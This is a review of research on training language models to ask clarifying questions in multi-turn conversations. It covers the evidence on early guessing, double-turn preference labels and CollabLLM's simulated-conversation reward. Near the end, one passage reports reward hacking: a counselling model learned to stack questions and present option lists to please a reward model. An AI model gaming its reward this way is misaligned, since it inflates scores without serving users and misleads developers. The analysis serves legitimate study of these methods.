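In the programming and mathematics conversations, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. This is only a correlation, and the problems that lead models to answer early may also be harder in other ways. But the researchers also saw how an early answer could do harm. Models built on their earlier attempts and kept assumptions that the user's later messages had contradicted. Even their correct final programs were 27% longer than those they wrote from a complete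 instruction.

Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions, 59.1 when the information came in pieces, and 76.6 when the user then restated everything in one last message. The model had the complete instruction by then, so the remaining loss of about 16 points must come from the earlier conversation.

This changes the correction rule, which assumed that a model is as accurate after a correction as it would have been without the wrong guess. Let a′ be its accuracy after a wrong guess and a correction. Asking is then better when

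(1 − p)(d + a − a′) > c.

In the football example, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question or correction, asking is better if accuracy after a correction falls from 0.9 to below 0.75. The loss that Laban and colleagues measured could be that large, but a model that asks also receives its information over several turns and may lose some accuracy too.

### Why models don't recover

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interpret the loss differently. They repeated four of the tasks with newer models and found a loss again. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with full instructions and 48.5% with the information in pieces. But they regard the early guess as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. They attribute the loss to the model misreading the user. The simulated user never objects to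 a wrong assumption and just supplies the next fact, which the model treats as approval of what it has said so far.

Real conversations could go better or worse than the simulated ones, depending on how people behave. Laban and colleagues think their simulation is easier than real life because the user always provides everything the task needs. But a real user might say "no, that's not what I meant", which the simulated user never did.

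Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the first model answers. It raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%. They argue that the information needed to identify the user's intent is missing from the conversation, so a larger model couldn't recover it either. This may be true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has stated everything, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message. Under one of the example rules, the rewriting model ignores the assistant's replies and uses only what the user said, so the method may work largely because it discards the assistant's earlier guesses.

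*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation. The researchers collected conversations that had ended in a wrong answer even though the model could usually solve the problem from a complete instruction, and used GPT-4o to trace each mistake to its source. Between 70% and 90% of the mistakes came from the model's own earlier replies, and the rest from new errors in the last turn. Final answers also resembled the previous reply about as closely when that history led to a wrong answer as when it led to a right one. The researchers call this "contextual inertia".

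The researchers found similar failures when the user stated a complete problem with some wrong numbers and corrected them later. A clarifying question wouldn't have helped, since nothing appeared to be missing. Asking better questions can therefore prevent some of these failures, but a model also has to stop relying on what it said before.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, show roughly how much each skill might contribute. They trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the models imitated conversations in which the assistant waits or asks questions until it has enough information, then answers. In the second, called self-distillation, one copy of each model saw the whole problem in a single message, another copy saw it spread over a conversation, and training moved the second copy's final answer closer to the first's.

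On mathematics problems, this training recovered 75–100% of the loss. Llama-3.1-8B went from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage and to 71.7% after the second, about what it had scored on single-message problems. Learning to wait or ask accounts for at most about 40% of that model's improvement, and possibly less, because the first stage also included practice at giving final answers. Instructing the models to wait, without training, made little difference and sometimes hurt performance.

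### How much reply-level judging explains

There is good evidence that models seldom asked clarifying questions as of early 2026, and that guessing can damage the rest of a conversation. There is weaker evidence that models seldom ask because each reply is judged alone. LLM judges seem to mark questions down somewhat, and preference training made small models worse at grounding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the VagueBench models to answer directly, but they didn't compare the models before and after it.

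The scarcity of questions in fine-tuning data could also lead models to ask rarely, and the Mistral experiment suggests that it affects clarifying questions more than DPO does. Training on problems with checkable answers may contribute too, since an answer checker gives no credit for a question. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on long chains of reasoning could weaken its ability to ask. Some models also fail to detect the ambiguity, and sometimes a guess is the better reply.

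Even where preference labels do discourage clarifying questions, these studies can't show whether the judges ignored the later turns, assumed one reading of the request, or thought the question itself was bad. To isolate the effect of judging each reply alone, researchers would have to give the same judges the same pairs of replies and vary only whether they see what happens next.

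## Judging a question after the user has answered it

With double-turn preferences, the judge compares two replies only after seeing what each one led to. The rest of training can stay the same. Zhang and colleagues, for example, still trained with DPO on pairs of candidate replies.

### From users' answers to a label

The procedure starts with one request and several users who might have sent it, each expecting a particular answer. The model writes several candidate replies, some of them clarifying questions and some direct answers. Each user answers every clarifying question according to what they meant, and the model then gives that user a final answer. A candidate's score is the share of users who got the answer they expected:

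score = (1/k) · Σ m(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer user i expected, ŷᵢ is the answer they got, and m is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. With a direct answer, every user gets the same ŷ. The higher-scoring candidate in a pair becomes the chosen reply, and if a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is chosen.

Suppose three users ask who won last year's football championship. Two mean American football and one means soccer.

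| Candidate reply | First user (American football) | Second user (American football) | Third user (soccer) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the American football champion | right | right | wrong | 2/3 |
| "Do you mean American football or soccer?" | right | right | right | 3/3 |
| "Would you like the final score too?" | right | right | wrong | 2/3 |

The question about the sport beats the direct answer. The question about the score doesn't change which champion the model names, so it ties with the direct answer, and a tie counts as a loss. Zhang and colleagues added the tie rule to discourage unnecessary questions, and it is the only penalty for asking. This makes c in the ask-or-guess rule close to zero, because a question wins if it satisfies even one more user than the direct answer does, whether there are three users or ten.

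### Counting every reading

Two of the three users get the right answer whether the model answers directly or asks a clarifying question first. If each user voted, with ties going to the direct answer, the direct answer would win two to one. Double-turn scoring averages the users' results before breaking ties, so the third user's wrong answer still counts. This avoids the bias that labeling by majority vote can introduce.

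Judging a question after the user has answered it also helps when judges assume they know what the user meant, because annotators don't have to imagine a reading other than their own, as long as someone in the group has that reading in mind.

The method needs several people's expected answers for each request, and more text. Comparing six clarifying questions for three users takes 18 user replies and 18 final answers, whereas a reply-level judge would read only the six questions.

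### Training on double-turn preferences

Zhang and colleagues simulated users from two datasets of short factual questions. NQ-Open contains real Google queries with answers from up to five annotators, and AmbigQA adds answers for other readings of some of those queries. They created one simulated user for each distinct answer, which gives every reading equal weight. Even if 90% of people who ask about football mean the same sport, the two sports count equally in the label, which therefore undervalues guessing the more common one.

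The base models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which are small and now long out of date. The researchers first fine-tuned each on clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then sampled six candidate questions per query, ranked them and applied DPO. A separate model gave the final answers. It was the same for every system that asked questions, so differences between those systems came from the questions.

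During training, a small fine-tuned model played the user, writing its reply from the query, the clarifying question and the answer the user expected. In testing, GPT-4 played the user, so a system couldn't do well just by adapting to the simulator it had trained with. If GPT-4 found no suitable reply, or its reply contained the expected answer, the attempt counted as wrong.

For comparison, the researchers ranked the same candidate questions with Starling, a reward model trained on ordinary preferences between single replies. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found. "Clear" queries have one expected answer, and "ambiguous" ones average 3.7.

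| System | Llama 2, clear | Llama 2, ambiguous | Llama 3, clear | Llama 3, ambiguous | Gemma, clear | Gemma, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 25.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 31.0 | 21.6 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 35.7 | 23.6 |
| Always asks, reward model's labels | 31.0 | 25.7 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 33.9 | 25.7 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 38.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

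Across all queries, double-turn labels beat the reward model's labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Only Llama 2 did clearly better with the reward model's labels than with fine-tuning alone.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of judging a reply by its consequences, because the candidates were the same and only the labels differed. But the double-turn labels also used the expected answers, which were not part of the reward model's input. A judge who knew that the users expected two different champions could probably pick the right question without seeing any later turns, so some of the gain may come from knowing the answers.

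### Clear and ambiguous queries

The labels improved results on clear queries by 6.7 to 7.3 points over the reward model's labels, but on ambiguous queries by only 2.5 to 5.0. This suggests that they didn't help mainly by teaching models to resolve ambiguity, which should have improved results on ambiguous queries the most.

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer even when the query is clear. But their examples suggest that the simulated user sometimes gives the answer away. For a query about when the *Sea of Monsters* film came out, the model asked whether the user meant the 2013 or the 2022 release. The simulated user, who could see the expected answer, chose 2013, and the model then gave the correct date, in August 2013. The model that answered directly had said 2010. A real person asking for a release date may not know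 the year. The test excluded replies that contained the full answer, but not those that contained part of it.

In another example, the model repeated the user's question about who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize. The simulated user replied "The individuals who won", which revealed that there was more than one winner.

Training could reinforce this habit, because a question that draws out a hint can score as well as one that resolves an ambiguity. Only about 10% of the NQ-Open training queries have more than one distinct answer. Each of the others had just one simulated user, so a question could raise the score only by helping the model find that user's answer. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from hints.

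### Choosing between asking and answering

These results show that double-turn labels pick better questions. They don't show that the labels teach a model when to ask, because each system either always asked or never did. To teach a model when to ask, the researchers trained another version on comparisons that included a direct answer. Preference training raised the share of queries on which this version asked a question from 12% to 56% with Llama 2, from 40% to 57% with Llama 3, and from 43% to 61% with Gemma. Labels assigned after the user's answer can therefore make a model ask more often, although the researchers did not train a version on single-turn labels for comparison.

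This version kept much less of the improvement. With Llama 2, its overall F1 was 24.3, compared with 32.8 for the system that always asked. Its choice of when to ask added little, since asking equally often on randomly chosen queries gave an F1 of 23.4.

Zhang and colleagues report a 3% improvement over existing methods in deciding when to ask. By their measure, a model should answer directly only if the query is clear and its own answer would be correct. With Llama 2, the model decided correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two earlier methods and 55.4% for random choice. When the researchers checked its decisions against human labels of which queries were ambiguous, it scored 53.7%, barely above random choice at 52.1%, while one earlier method scored 59.0%. The model seems to have learned more about when its own answer would be wrong than about when the user's meaning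 was unclear.

### Answering after the clarification

A clarifying question scores well only if the model uses the user's answer well. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tested this with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about tables in financial reports. In one conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales, and the assistant asks which product category they mean. When the user says frozen kefir, the assistant still has to find the sales for two years, 1,434 and 1,617 (in thousands of dollars), and calculate the 12.76% increase.

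Before fine-tuning, the models asked on 0.3% and 5% of the ambiguous turns. Afterwards they asked on 68% and 71%, and still answered directly on about 99% of the clear turns. But when they asked on an ambiguous turn, Llama's final answer was correct only 28% of the time and Qwen's 18%.

Su and Healey's conclusion that answering after the clarification is now the main bottleneck is only partly right. The models got just 38% and 36% of the clear questions right when they answered them directly, and much of the error came from reading the tables and doing the arithmetic. Some failures also came from poor clarifying questions rather than misuse of the answer, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" if the model asked for the wrong information. The differences of 10 and 18 points between clear and ambiguous turns better indicate what went wrong in the clarification itself.

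These failures lower the value of asking. The ask-or-guess rule assumed the same accuracy a whether the model guessed the right reading or learned it from the user. Let b be its accuracy after asking. Asking is then worth b − c, guessing is still worth ap, and the model should ask when

b − ap > c.

In the football example, b has to be above 0.64. For Su and Healey's models, accuracy on clear turns can serve as a rough value for a. With these values, even if answering questions is no burden to the user, Llama should guess when the most likely reading has a probability above about 75%, and Qwen should guess when it is above about 50%.

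Stronger models do better, but they also fail on many questions after learning what the user meant. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a simulated user who answered questions and corrected wrong assumptions until the model knew which reading the user intended. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered 65% of the AmbigQA questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 63%, while two smaller open models managed 31% and 34%. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity lowered its accuracy slightly, to 60%. The model's knowledge mattered more than whether it learned the intended reading from a question or a correction.

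An extra exchange can itself lower accuracy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, tasks whose details arrived over several messages. Adding two messages in which the user went over an existing requirement without changing it lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 51.0%. The answer to a good clarifying question provides new information, which these messages did not, so a loss of this size would usually be worth accepting.

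### Labels from a weak model's follow-up

The labels also change if the model makes poor use of the user's answer. Suppose the football model names the wrong soccer champion even after the third user explains what they meant. Asking the question then satisfies two of the three users, the same number as answering directly, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

The label is correct for this model, since asking wouldn't have helped. But it becomes outdated once the model's follow-up answers improve, and a model that has learned not to ask gets little practice at using what users tell it. DPO on a fixed dataset can't correct this unless developers generate the follow-ups again.

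Weak follow-ups also make comparisons between questions less informative. Suppose a good question leads to the right answer 28% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. With a single user and one follow-up for each, about 68% of comparisons tie, and the useless question wins 22% of the rest. When a question is compared with a direct answer and both end up wrong, the tie rule makes training favour the wrong guess. This happens more often with weaker models.

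Developers could have a stronger model write the follow-ups, but the labels would then give questions credit for answers that the trained model can't give. Even using separate models to ask and answer can make questions look more useful than they will be in a single chat model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, merging the two models lowered overall F1 by 2 to 4 points.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) offer some evidence for keeping the judging model fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability a model gave to the right answer. The trained model asked on 87% of ambiguous turns when a frozen copy of the model supplied that probability, but on 23% when the model in training supplied it. F1 after asking was also lower in the second case, at 0.36 compared with 0.77. Each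 figure comes from a single training run.

The F1 score of 0.77 also suggests that training can improve answers after a clarification, but it isn't comparable with Su and Healey's 18% because F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. The model also asked questions on 26% of the clear turns, and clear turns outnumber ambiguous ones about five to one, so most of the conversations in which it asked probably didn't need a question.

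### Stopping after one exchange

Double-turn scoring lets the assistant reply again after a question but not after a guess. If the third user in the football example could correct the direct answer, all three users would be satisfied either way, and the tie would go to the direct answer. A fairer comparison would follow both conversations for the same number of turns and count the user's effort, which would require simulating more turns.

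One question may also be too few. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions such as "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" The answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. GPT-5 got 95% right when told which reading the user intended. When the models had to find out for themselves, GPT-5 got 20% right and no model got above 44%. The simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, and the questions had on average the equivalent of four to five equally likely readings, so a model would typically need two or three answers. But more questions don't automatically help, and GPT-5's accuracy fell to 1.5% when it was required to ask four rounds of them.

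Zhang and colleagues also limited the model to one short answer or one question, so it couldn't cover several readings at once or decline when it didn't know. A program could easily score the short factual answers by checking each one against the answer the user expected. An essay or a travel plan has no reference answer, so somebody has to judge the result, and having answered a question may affect that person's judgement.

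In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people prepared advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions, and the advice followed the preferences they gave. Some of the advice broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one. Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed replies unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81. They also accepted more of the correct replies, perhaps because the advice suited them better. But they accepted flaws more often in the parts of the advice that the questions had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%). Annotators who label a conversation after answering the model's question could likewise overrate it.

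## Multiturn-aware rewards that simulate the rest of the conversation

Double-turn preferences follow a question through only one exchange. CollabLLM, a training method from Wu and colleagues, follows any kind of reply through several exchanges with a simulated user and scores the resulting conversation. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and several later papers build on the method or use it as a baseline.

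Suppose a user has a goal g, such as a particular function they want written. The model sees the conversation so far, h, but not the goal, and it gives a reply m. The multiturn-aware reward (MR) for that reply is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)]

Here f is everything that follows the reply, R* is a score for the whole conversation, and E is the average over the ways the conversation might continue. MR is nearly the same as the action value Q(s, a) with a single reward at the end and no discounting, except that MR applies to one particular goal. Since the model can't see the goal, its best reply is the one with the highest MR on average across the goals the user might have.

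Wu and colleagues estimate this average by simulating several conversations from the same point, because a real user sees only one reply and reacts to it once. They contrast this with methods that score finished conversations and reinforce the replies in those that scored well. A reply can appear in many successful conversations because the requests were easy. Trying two replies to the same request shows how each affects the outcome, at least for a simulated user.

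### Scoring a whole conversation

The score R* has three parts:

R* = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

To compute the task score, the method extracts the final solution from the conversation and compares it with a reference. For code, it checks whether the program passes a set of tests. For mathematics, an LLM judge checks the last answer. For documents, it uses BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the text shares with a target article.

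The second part penalises length. λ is the penalty for each token, meaning each word or word piece that the user has to read or write. It is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so the penalty reaches its cap of 1 at 10,000 and 2,000 tokens respectively. Extra text past the cap adds no further penalty, which could matter in mathematics, where even the best trained model wrote an average of 2,370 tokens per test conversation.

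For the third part of the reward, an LLM judge rates the assistant's interactivity from 0 to 1. The rubric gives the top mark to an assistant that is engaging and "asks all relevant questions". A clarifying question can therefore increase the overall reward both by leading to a better solution and by improving the interactivity rating.

Suppose a reply to a coding request leads to three simulated conversations of 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. The first two end with a working program and the third doesn't, and the judge rates interactivity at 0.8 each time. The scores are 1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5, 1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4 and 0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. The estimated MR is their average, about 1.07.

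### From simulated conversations to training

At each point in a conversation, the method goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate replies.
2. After each candidate, a user simulator writes the next message and the assistant answers it. This continues for a fixed number of exchanges. The simulator is a language model prompted to play a person with goal g who gives vague requests at first and sometimes makes mistakes.
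3. The method repeats the simulation several times for each candidate, scores every conversation with R*, and averages the scores.
4. A training algorithm makes the replies with higher averages more likely.

The forward window, w, is the number of exchanges in the second step. Wu and colleagues count a user message and the reply to it as one turn, so w = 2 adds four messages. They used w = 2 and three simulations per candidate in all their main experiments. With only three simulations, a reply that leads to success half the time will succeed in all of them or none of them a quarter of the time, so many individual rankings must be wrong.

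The first training data came from simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant and GPT-4o-mini played the user. After ranking the candidate replies, the researchers continued the conversation from the best one, using the user message that had followed it in simulation, and then ranked the next set of candidates. They built 500 conversations of about five turns for each kind of task. Supervised fine-tuning imitated the top-ranked replies, while DPO used higher-ranked replies as the chosen examples and lower-ranked ones as the rejected examples. Unlike in ordinary preference data, the rejected reply also had a continuation, which affected its score.

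Because GPT-4o wrote the follow-ups, this offline data can overrate questions for a weaker model. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by training two more versions online, where the model itself takes part in the simulations. They trained one with PPO, starting from the fine-tuned model, and the other with DPO, starting from the offline DPO model.

Simulating one goal at a time causes another weakness, which online training doesn't remove. Each DPO pair records only which reply won for one user, so in the football example 60% of the pairs would favour the guess, and the majority-vote bias returns. Double-turn labels avoid this bias, and so does PPO, because it uses the size of the reward. The problem is probably mild on CollabLLM's tasks, where a short first request leaves so much open that a guess would suit almost nobody.

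### What looking ahead costs

With n candidates and S simulations of each, scoring the replies at one point in a conversation takes

n × [1 + S(2w + 1)]

model calls. Each candidate takes one call to write. Each simulation then needs w user messages, w replies and one call to the judge.

Comparing two candidate replies with the usual settings takes 2 × [1 + 3 × 5] = 32 calls. The total is 20 with w = 1 and 44 with w = 3. A reply-level judge that scores each candidate separately would need only 4, including the two to write the replies. The three training sets contain 7,457 turns in total, so producing one pair at every turn with the usual settings would have taken about 239,000 calls. Online training repeats this process as the model changes. GRPO with eight candidates, for instance, would need 128 calls per prompt.

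This is still far cheaper than hiring people to continue every conversation, and the method doesn't need a separate reward model. But a reply gets no credit for anything that happens after the window closes. With w = 2, for example, a question whose answer only becomes useful in the fourth exchange is scored as if it hadn't helped.

### One request and two replies

Wu and colleagues illustrate the reward with a user who asks for a Python function, `task_func`, to tokenize (split up) a text file using the language-processing library NLTK. One reply provides a complete function straight away. The function also converts the text to lowercase, strips the punctuation and removes common words such as "the", none of which the user asked for. The simulated user later objects to some of these choices, but the final program still fails because common words are missing from its output.

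In the other reply, the model asks which version of NLTK the user has, which tokenizer they want and whether the function should handle errors. It also says it will keep the punctuation unless told otherwise. The simulated user doesn't know the version, wants the basic tokenizer and simple error handling, and confirms that the punctuation should stay. The model then writes a program that passes every test.

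An LLM judge of helpfulness gave the first reply the higher score. The task score was 0 for both, since one reply's program was wrong and the other reply had no program. Adding length and interactivity, without simulation, put the question slightly ahead. MR put it far ahead, especially with w = 2 or 3, because by then the simulated conversation usually included the program.

The helpfulness judge's prompt included the user's intent as well as the conversation. The judge could therefore have detected that the first reply did things the user didn't want, so its mistake wasn't simply misreading an ambiguous request. It had no later turns to judge, and it preferred the reply that looked more complete. This is only one example, picked by the researchers to illustrate their method, but it separates the reply-level judge's two mistakes better than most of the larger studies do.

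MR scores the reply as a unit, so the question about the NLTK version shares the credit with the other two even though it achieved nothing. The model would learn to drop that question only if the reply were compared with a similar one that left it out.

### Results on simulated tasks

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, and tested it with simulated users on writing 100 articles, solving 600 programming problems and solving 200 hard competition mathematics problems. They compared the trained model with the original, both with and without a prompt telling the original to ask clarifying questions and be proactive. In the table, task scores are percentages and interactivity runs from 0 to 1.

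| Model | Documents, BLEU | Documents, interactivity | Code, pass rate | Code, interactivity | Math, accuracy | Math, interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 0.46 | 9.3 | 0.22 | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 0.62 | 11.0 | 0.34 | 12.5 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.2 | 0.68 | 11.7 | 0.42 | 13.5 | 0.58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 0.78 | 14.0 | 0.41 | 13.0 | 0.52 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 0.82 | 12.3 | 0.47 | 15.5 | 0.50 |
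| Online DPO | 36.8 | 0.92 | 13.0 | 0.52 | 16.5 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the best baseline. This is the average relative gain of online DPO over the prompted model: 5.1% on documents, 18.2% on code and 32.0% on mathematics. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The mathematics gain, which contributes most to the average, comes from solving 33 of the 200 problems instead of 25, and chance could produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time. All four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, which is more reassuring.

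The conversations also became shorter, so the better results didn't come from longer exchanges. Online DPO used 8% fewer tokens than the prompted model on documents, 13% fewer on code and 18% fewer on mathematics.

The reported gain in interactivity is 46.3%, again as an average relative to the best baseline. For mathematics, however, the calculation uses the original model's score of 0.44, although the prompted model scored higher, at 0.46. Using 0.46 lowers the average gain to about 44%, still much more than the gain in task performance.

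Some of the improvement may not come from looking ahead. The training data came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, and imitating a stronger model's conversations could help regardless of which reward selected them. To find out how much the reward contributes, the researchers also compared different rewards on the document task.

### What the window and the interactivity score contribute

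This ablation compared three immediate rewards with MR at w = 1, 2 and 3. The immediate rewards were a judge's helpfulness score, the task score alone, and all three parts of R* with no simulation (equivalent to w = 0). Wu and colleagues report that MR did better than the immediate rewards on every measure and that a longer window generally helped. They chose w = 2 to balance these gains against the extra simulation a longer window needs.

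The effect on the documents was tiny. Wu and colleagues report BLEU scores between 36.5 and 37.3 for all six rewards. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of a similar document task with another small model and got scores with standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.8 points, so differences under one point could easily be noise. Conversations differed more across the six rewards in length, from 1,840 to 2,190 tokens, and in interactivity, from 0.54 to 0.70. On this task, looking ahead seems to have made conversations shorter and more interactive without making the articles much better.

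The lowest of those interactivity scores is still above the original model's 0.46, so some of the increase came from training on this kind of conversation, whichever reward was used. The choice among the six rewards can account for at most 0.16 of the increase.

R* includes interactivity, so a higher interactivity score partly means that the model learned what it was rewarded for. To estimate roughly how large a part this could be, we can apply the formula to the test results for online DPO and the original model, which gives the following changes in reward.

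| Task | From the task score | From shorter conversations | From interactivity | Interactivity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 83% |
| Code | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 63% |
| Math | 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 | 74% |

The mathematics conversations gain nothing from being shorter because both averages are above the cap. These shares are approximate, since the test conversations ran to their end while training looked only two exchanges ahead. But they suggest that the judge's rating of the assistant's interactivity counted for more than the quality of what it produced. The result doesn't show that users would find the model twice as engaging, because the judge's rubric counts relevant questions as engagement.

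The cleanest test would be to look ahead with the interactivity score left out, and the ablation has no such version. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, come close. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on versions of CollabLLM's document and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final result and brevity. They scored each simulated conversation once instead of running new simulations for every reply. With three standard algorithms, BLEU rose from 25.0 to between 37.4 and 40.6, and accuracy in mathematics rose from 25.8% to between 26.4% and 29.1%. (Dividing the reward among the turns raised both further.)

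Rewarding later outcomes can therefore improve a model without any direct reward for interactivity. It is less clear whether it makes the model ask more questions. In the document task, the model's total output fell from about 2,400 tokens per conversation to between 360 and 840, roughly the length of one or two short articles. The model may have learned to write one good draft of the right length instead of finding out what the user wanted.

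A model can also exploit a judge that rewards questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model for clinical counselling in simulated conversations. A reward model scored each reply given the conversation before it, and the reward for the conversation was the average of those scores. The model learned to stack several questions in one reply and to present questions as lists of options, just as it had when trained on single replies. The later turns in this setup add more reply-level scores but don't measure the outcome, so they offer little protection against this. The task score in R* should offer more, as long as the interactivity score doesn't outweigh it.

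### Asking on a different task

Wu and colleagues tested whether the habit of asking carries over by giving the model they had trained on programming a set of questions about short stories, called Abg-CoQA. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and then goes home. "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child. The researchers checked whether each model asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous and answered when it was clear.

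| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| The same model after CollabLLM training | 52.8% | 72.3% |

Training on code more than tripled the rate of asking about ambiguous stories, a surprisingly large effect for such a different task. It also raised the rate of needless questions from 9.6% to 27.7%. The second column counts only whether the model answered directly, not whether the answer was right, so it isn't evidence that the model's reading ability declined.

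Wu and colleagues emphasise the average of the two columns, which rose from 53.3% to 62.6%. This average treats ambiguous and clear questions as equally common, but the F1 scores they also report imply that the test had seven or eight clear questions for every ambiguous one. At that ratio, about four in five of the trained model's clarifying questions were about stories that needed no clarification.

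The same was true of the original model's questions, so training made the model ask about three times as often with roughly the same accuracy. If it had asked the additional questions at random, only about 12% of them would have been about ambiguous items, but about 21% were. The model therefore learned something about when to ask, though it mostly learned to ask more often. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of item, was 55.1, above the original model's 53.3 but below GPT-4o's 56.6, even though GPT-4o hardly ever asked.

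On their project page, Wu and colleagues argue that the reward should teach the model when to ask. In principle, it should, because a needless question adds tokens and lowers the reward. But in the programming task, 50 extra tokens lower the reward by only 0.025, which a small rise in the interactivity score would more than offset. The simulated programmers were also designed to withhold details at first, so the model had little practice with users whose first message was complete.

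### The study with 201 people

The researchers also tested the method with 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, assigning each to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic, made notes on what they wanted to say, and then exchanged at least eight messages with an assistant. The assistant was the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM, and participants didn't know which. They rated the interaction every three exchanges, then the document and the whole interaction at the end, all on scales from 1 to 10.

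According to the paper's abstract, CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. This appears to be a gain of 17.6 percentage points in top ratings, since 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. The percentages are consistent with 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61. If the two assistants were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time in twenty.

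Average ratings differed much less. In an article for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM beat the best baseline by 0.12 points on document quality and 0.14 on interaction. With groups of this size, such small differences could well be due to chance. Most people were satisfied with every assistant. Of the original model's users, 88.5% rated their document at least "good", compared with 91.4% of CollabLLM's.

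CollabLLM's users also finished about two minutes (10.4%) sooner than the original model's users, who took roughly 21 minutes, and 15.6% sooner than the prompted model's users. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". One participant liked CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", but another had to repeat information to it. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of the other two rose as the conversation went on.

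The study provides modest evidence that people prefer the trained model, and somewhat better evidence that it wastes less of their time than a model prompted to ask clarifying questions. It can't show that simulating later turns caused these differences, because it didn't include an assistant trained on the same GPT-4o conversations with an immediate reward.

### Later results

Developers can now run CollabLLM's method with verl, an open-source training library. verl's *Recipe* (2025) uses GRPO and lets developers change the reward's components and their weights. Its example for mathematics gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and subtracts 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the penalty in the original experiments. *CollabSciReM* (2026) trains two models for scientific conversations. The models differ only in their reward. One uses a CollabLLM-style reward, and the other replaces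 it with a reward designed for science.

The gains from the offline version have not carried over well to a newer model. Wang, Yuan and colleagues reproduced it on Gemma-3-4B, which solved 82.3% of the mathematics problems in their version of the test both before and after offline DPO with MR. Its BLEU score on documents rose only from 32.2 to 33.1. Conversations became slightly shorter on both tasks.

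Training the same model on its own complete conversations, with only the final result as reward, raised its accuracy in mathematics to 89.3%. The researchers conclude that a model has to be trained on the consequences of its own replies. This is consistent with the weak results from using GPT-4o's follow-ups, although they didn't reproduce the online versions of CollabLLM, in which the model also takes part in the conversations. Training on its own conversations wasn't enough by itself. On documents, BLEU fell to 26.1 with a prompted user simulator, well below the untrained model, and rose to 34.6 only with a simulator trained to imitate users.

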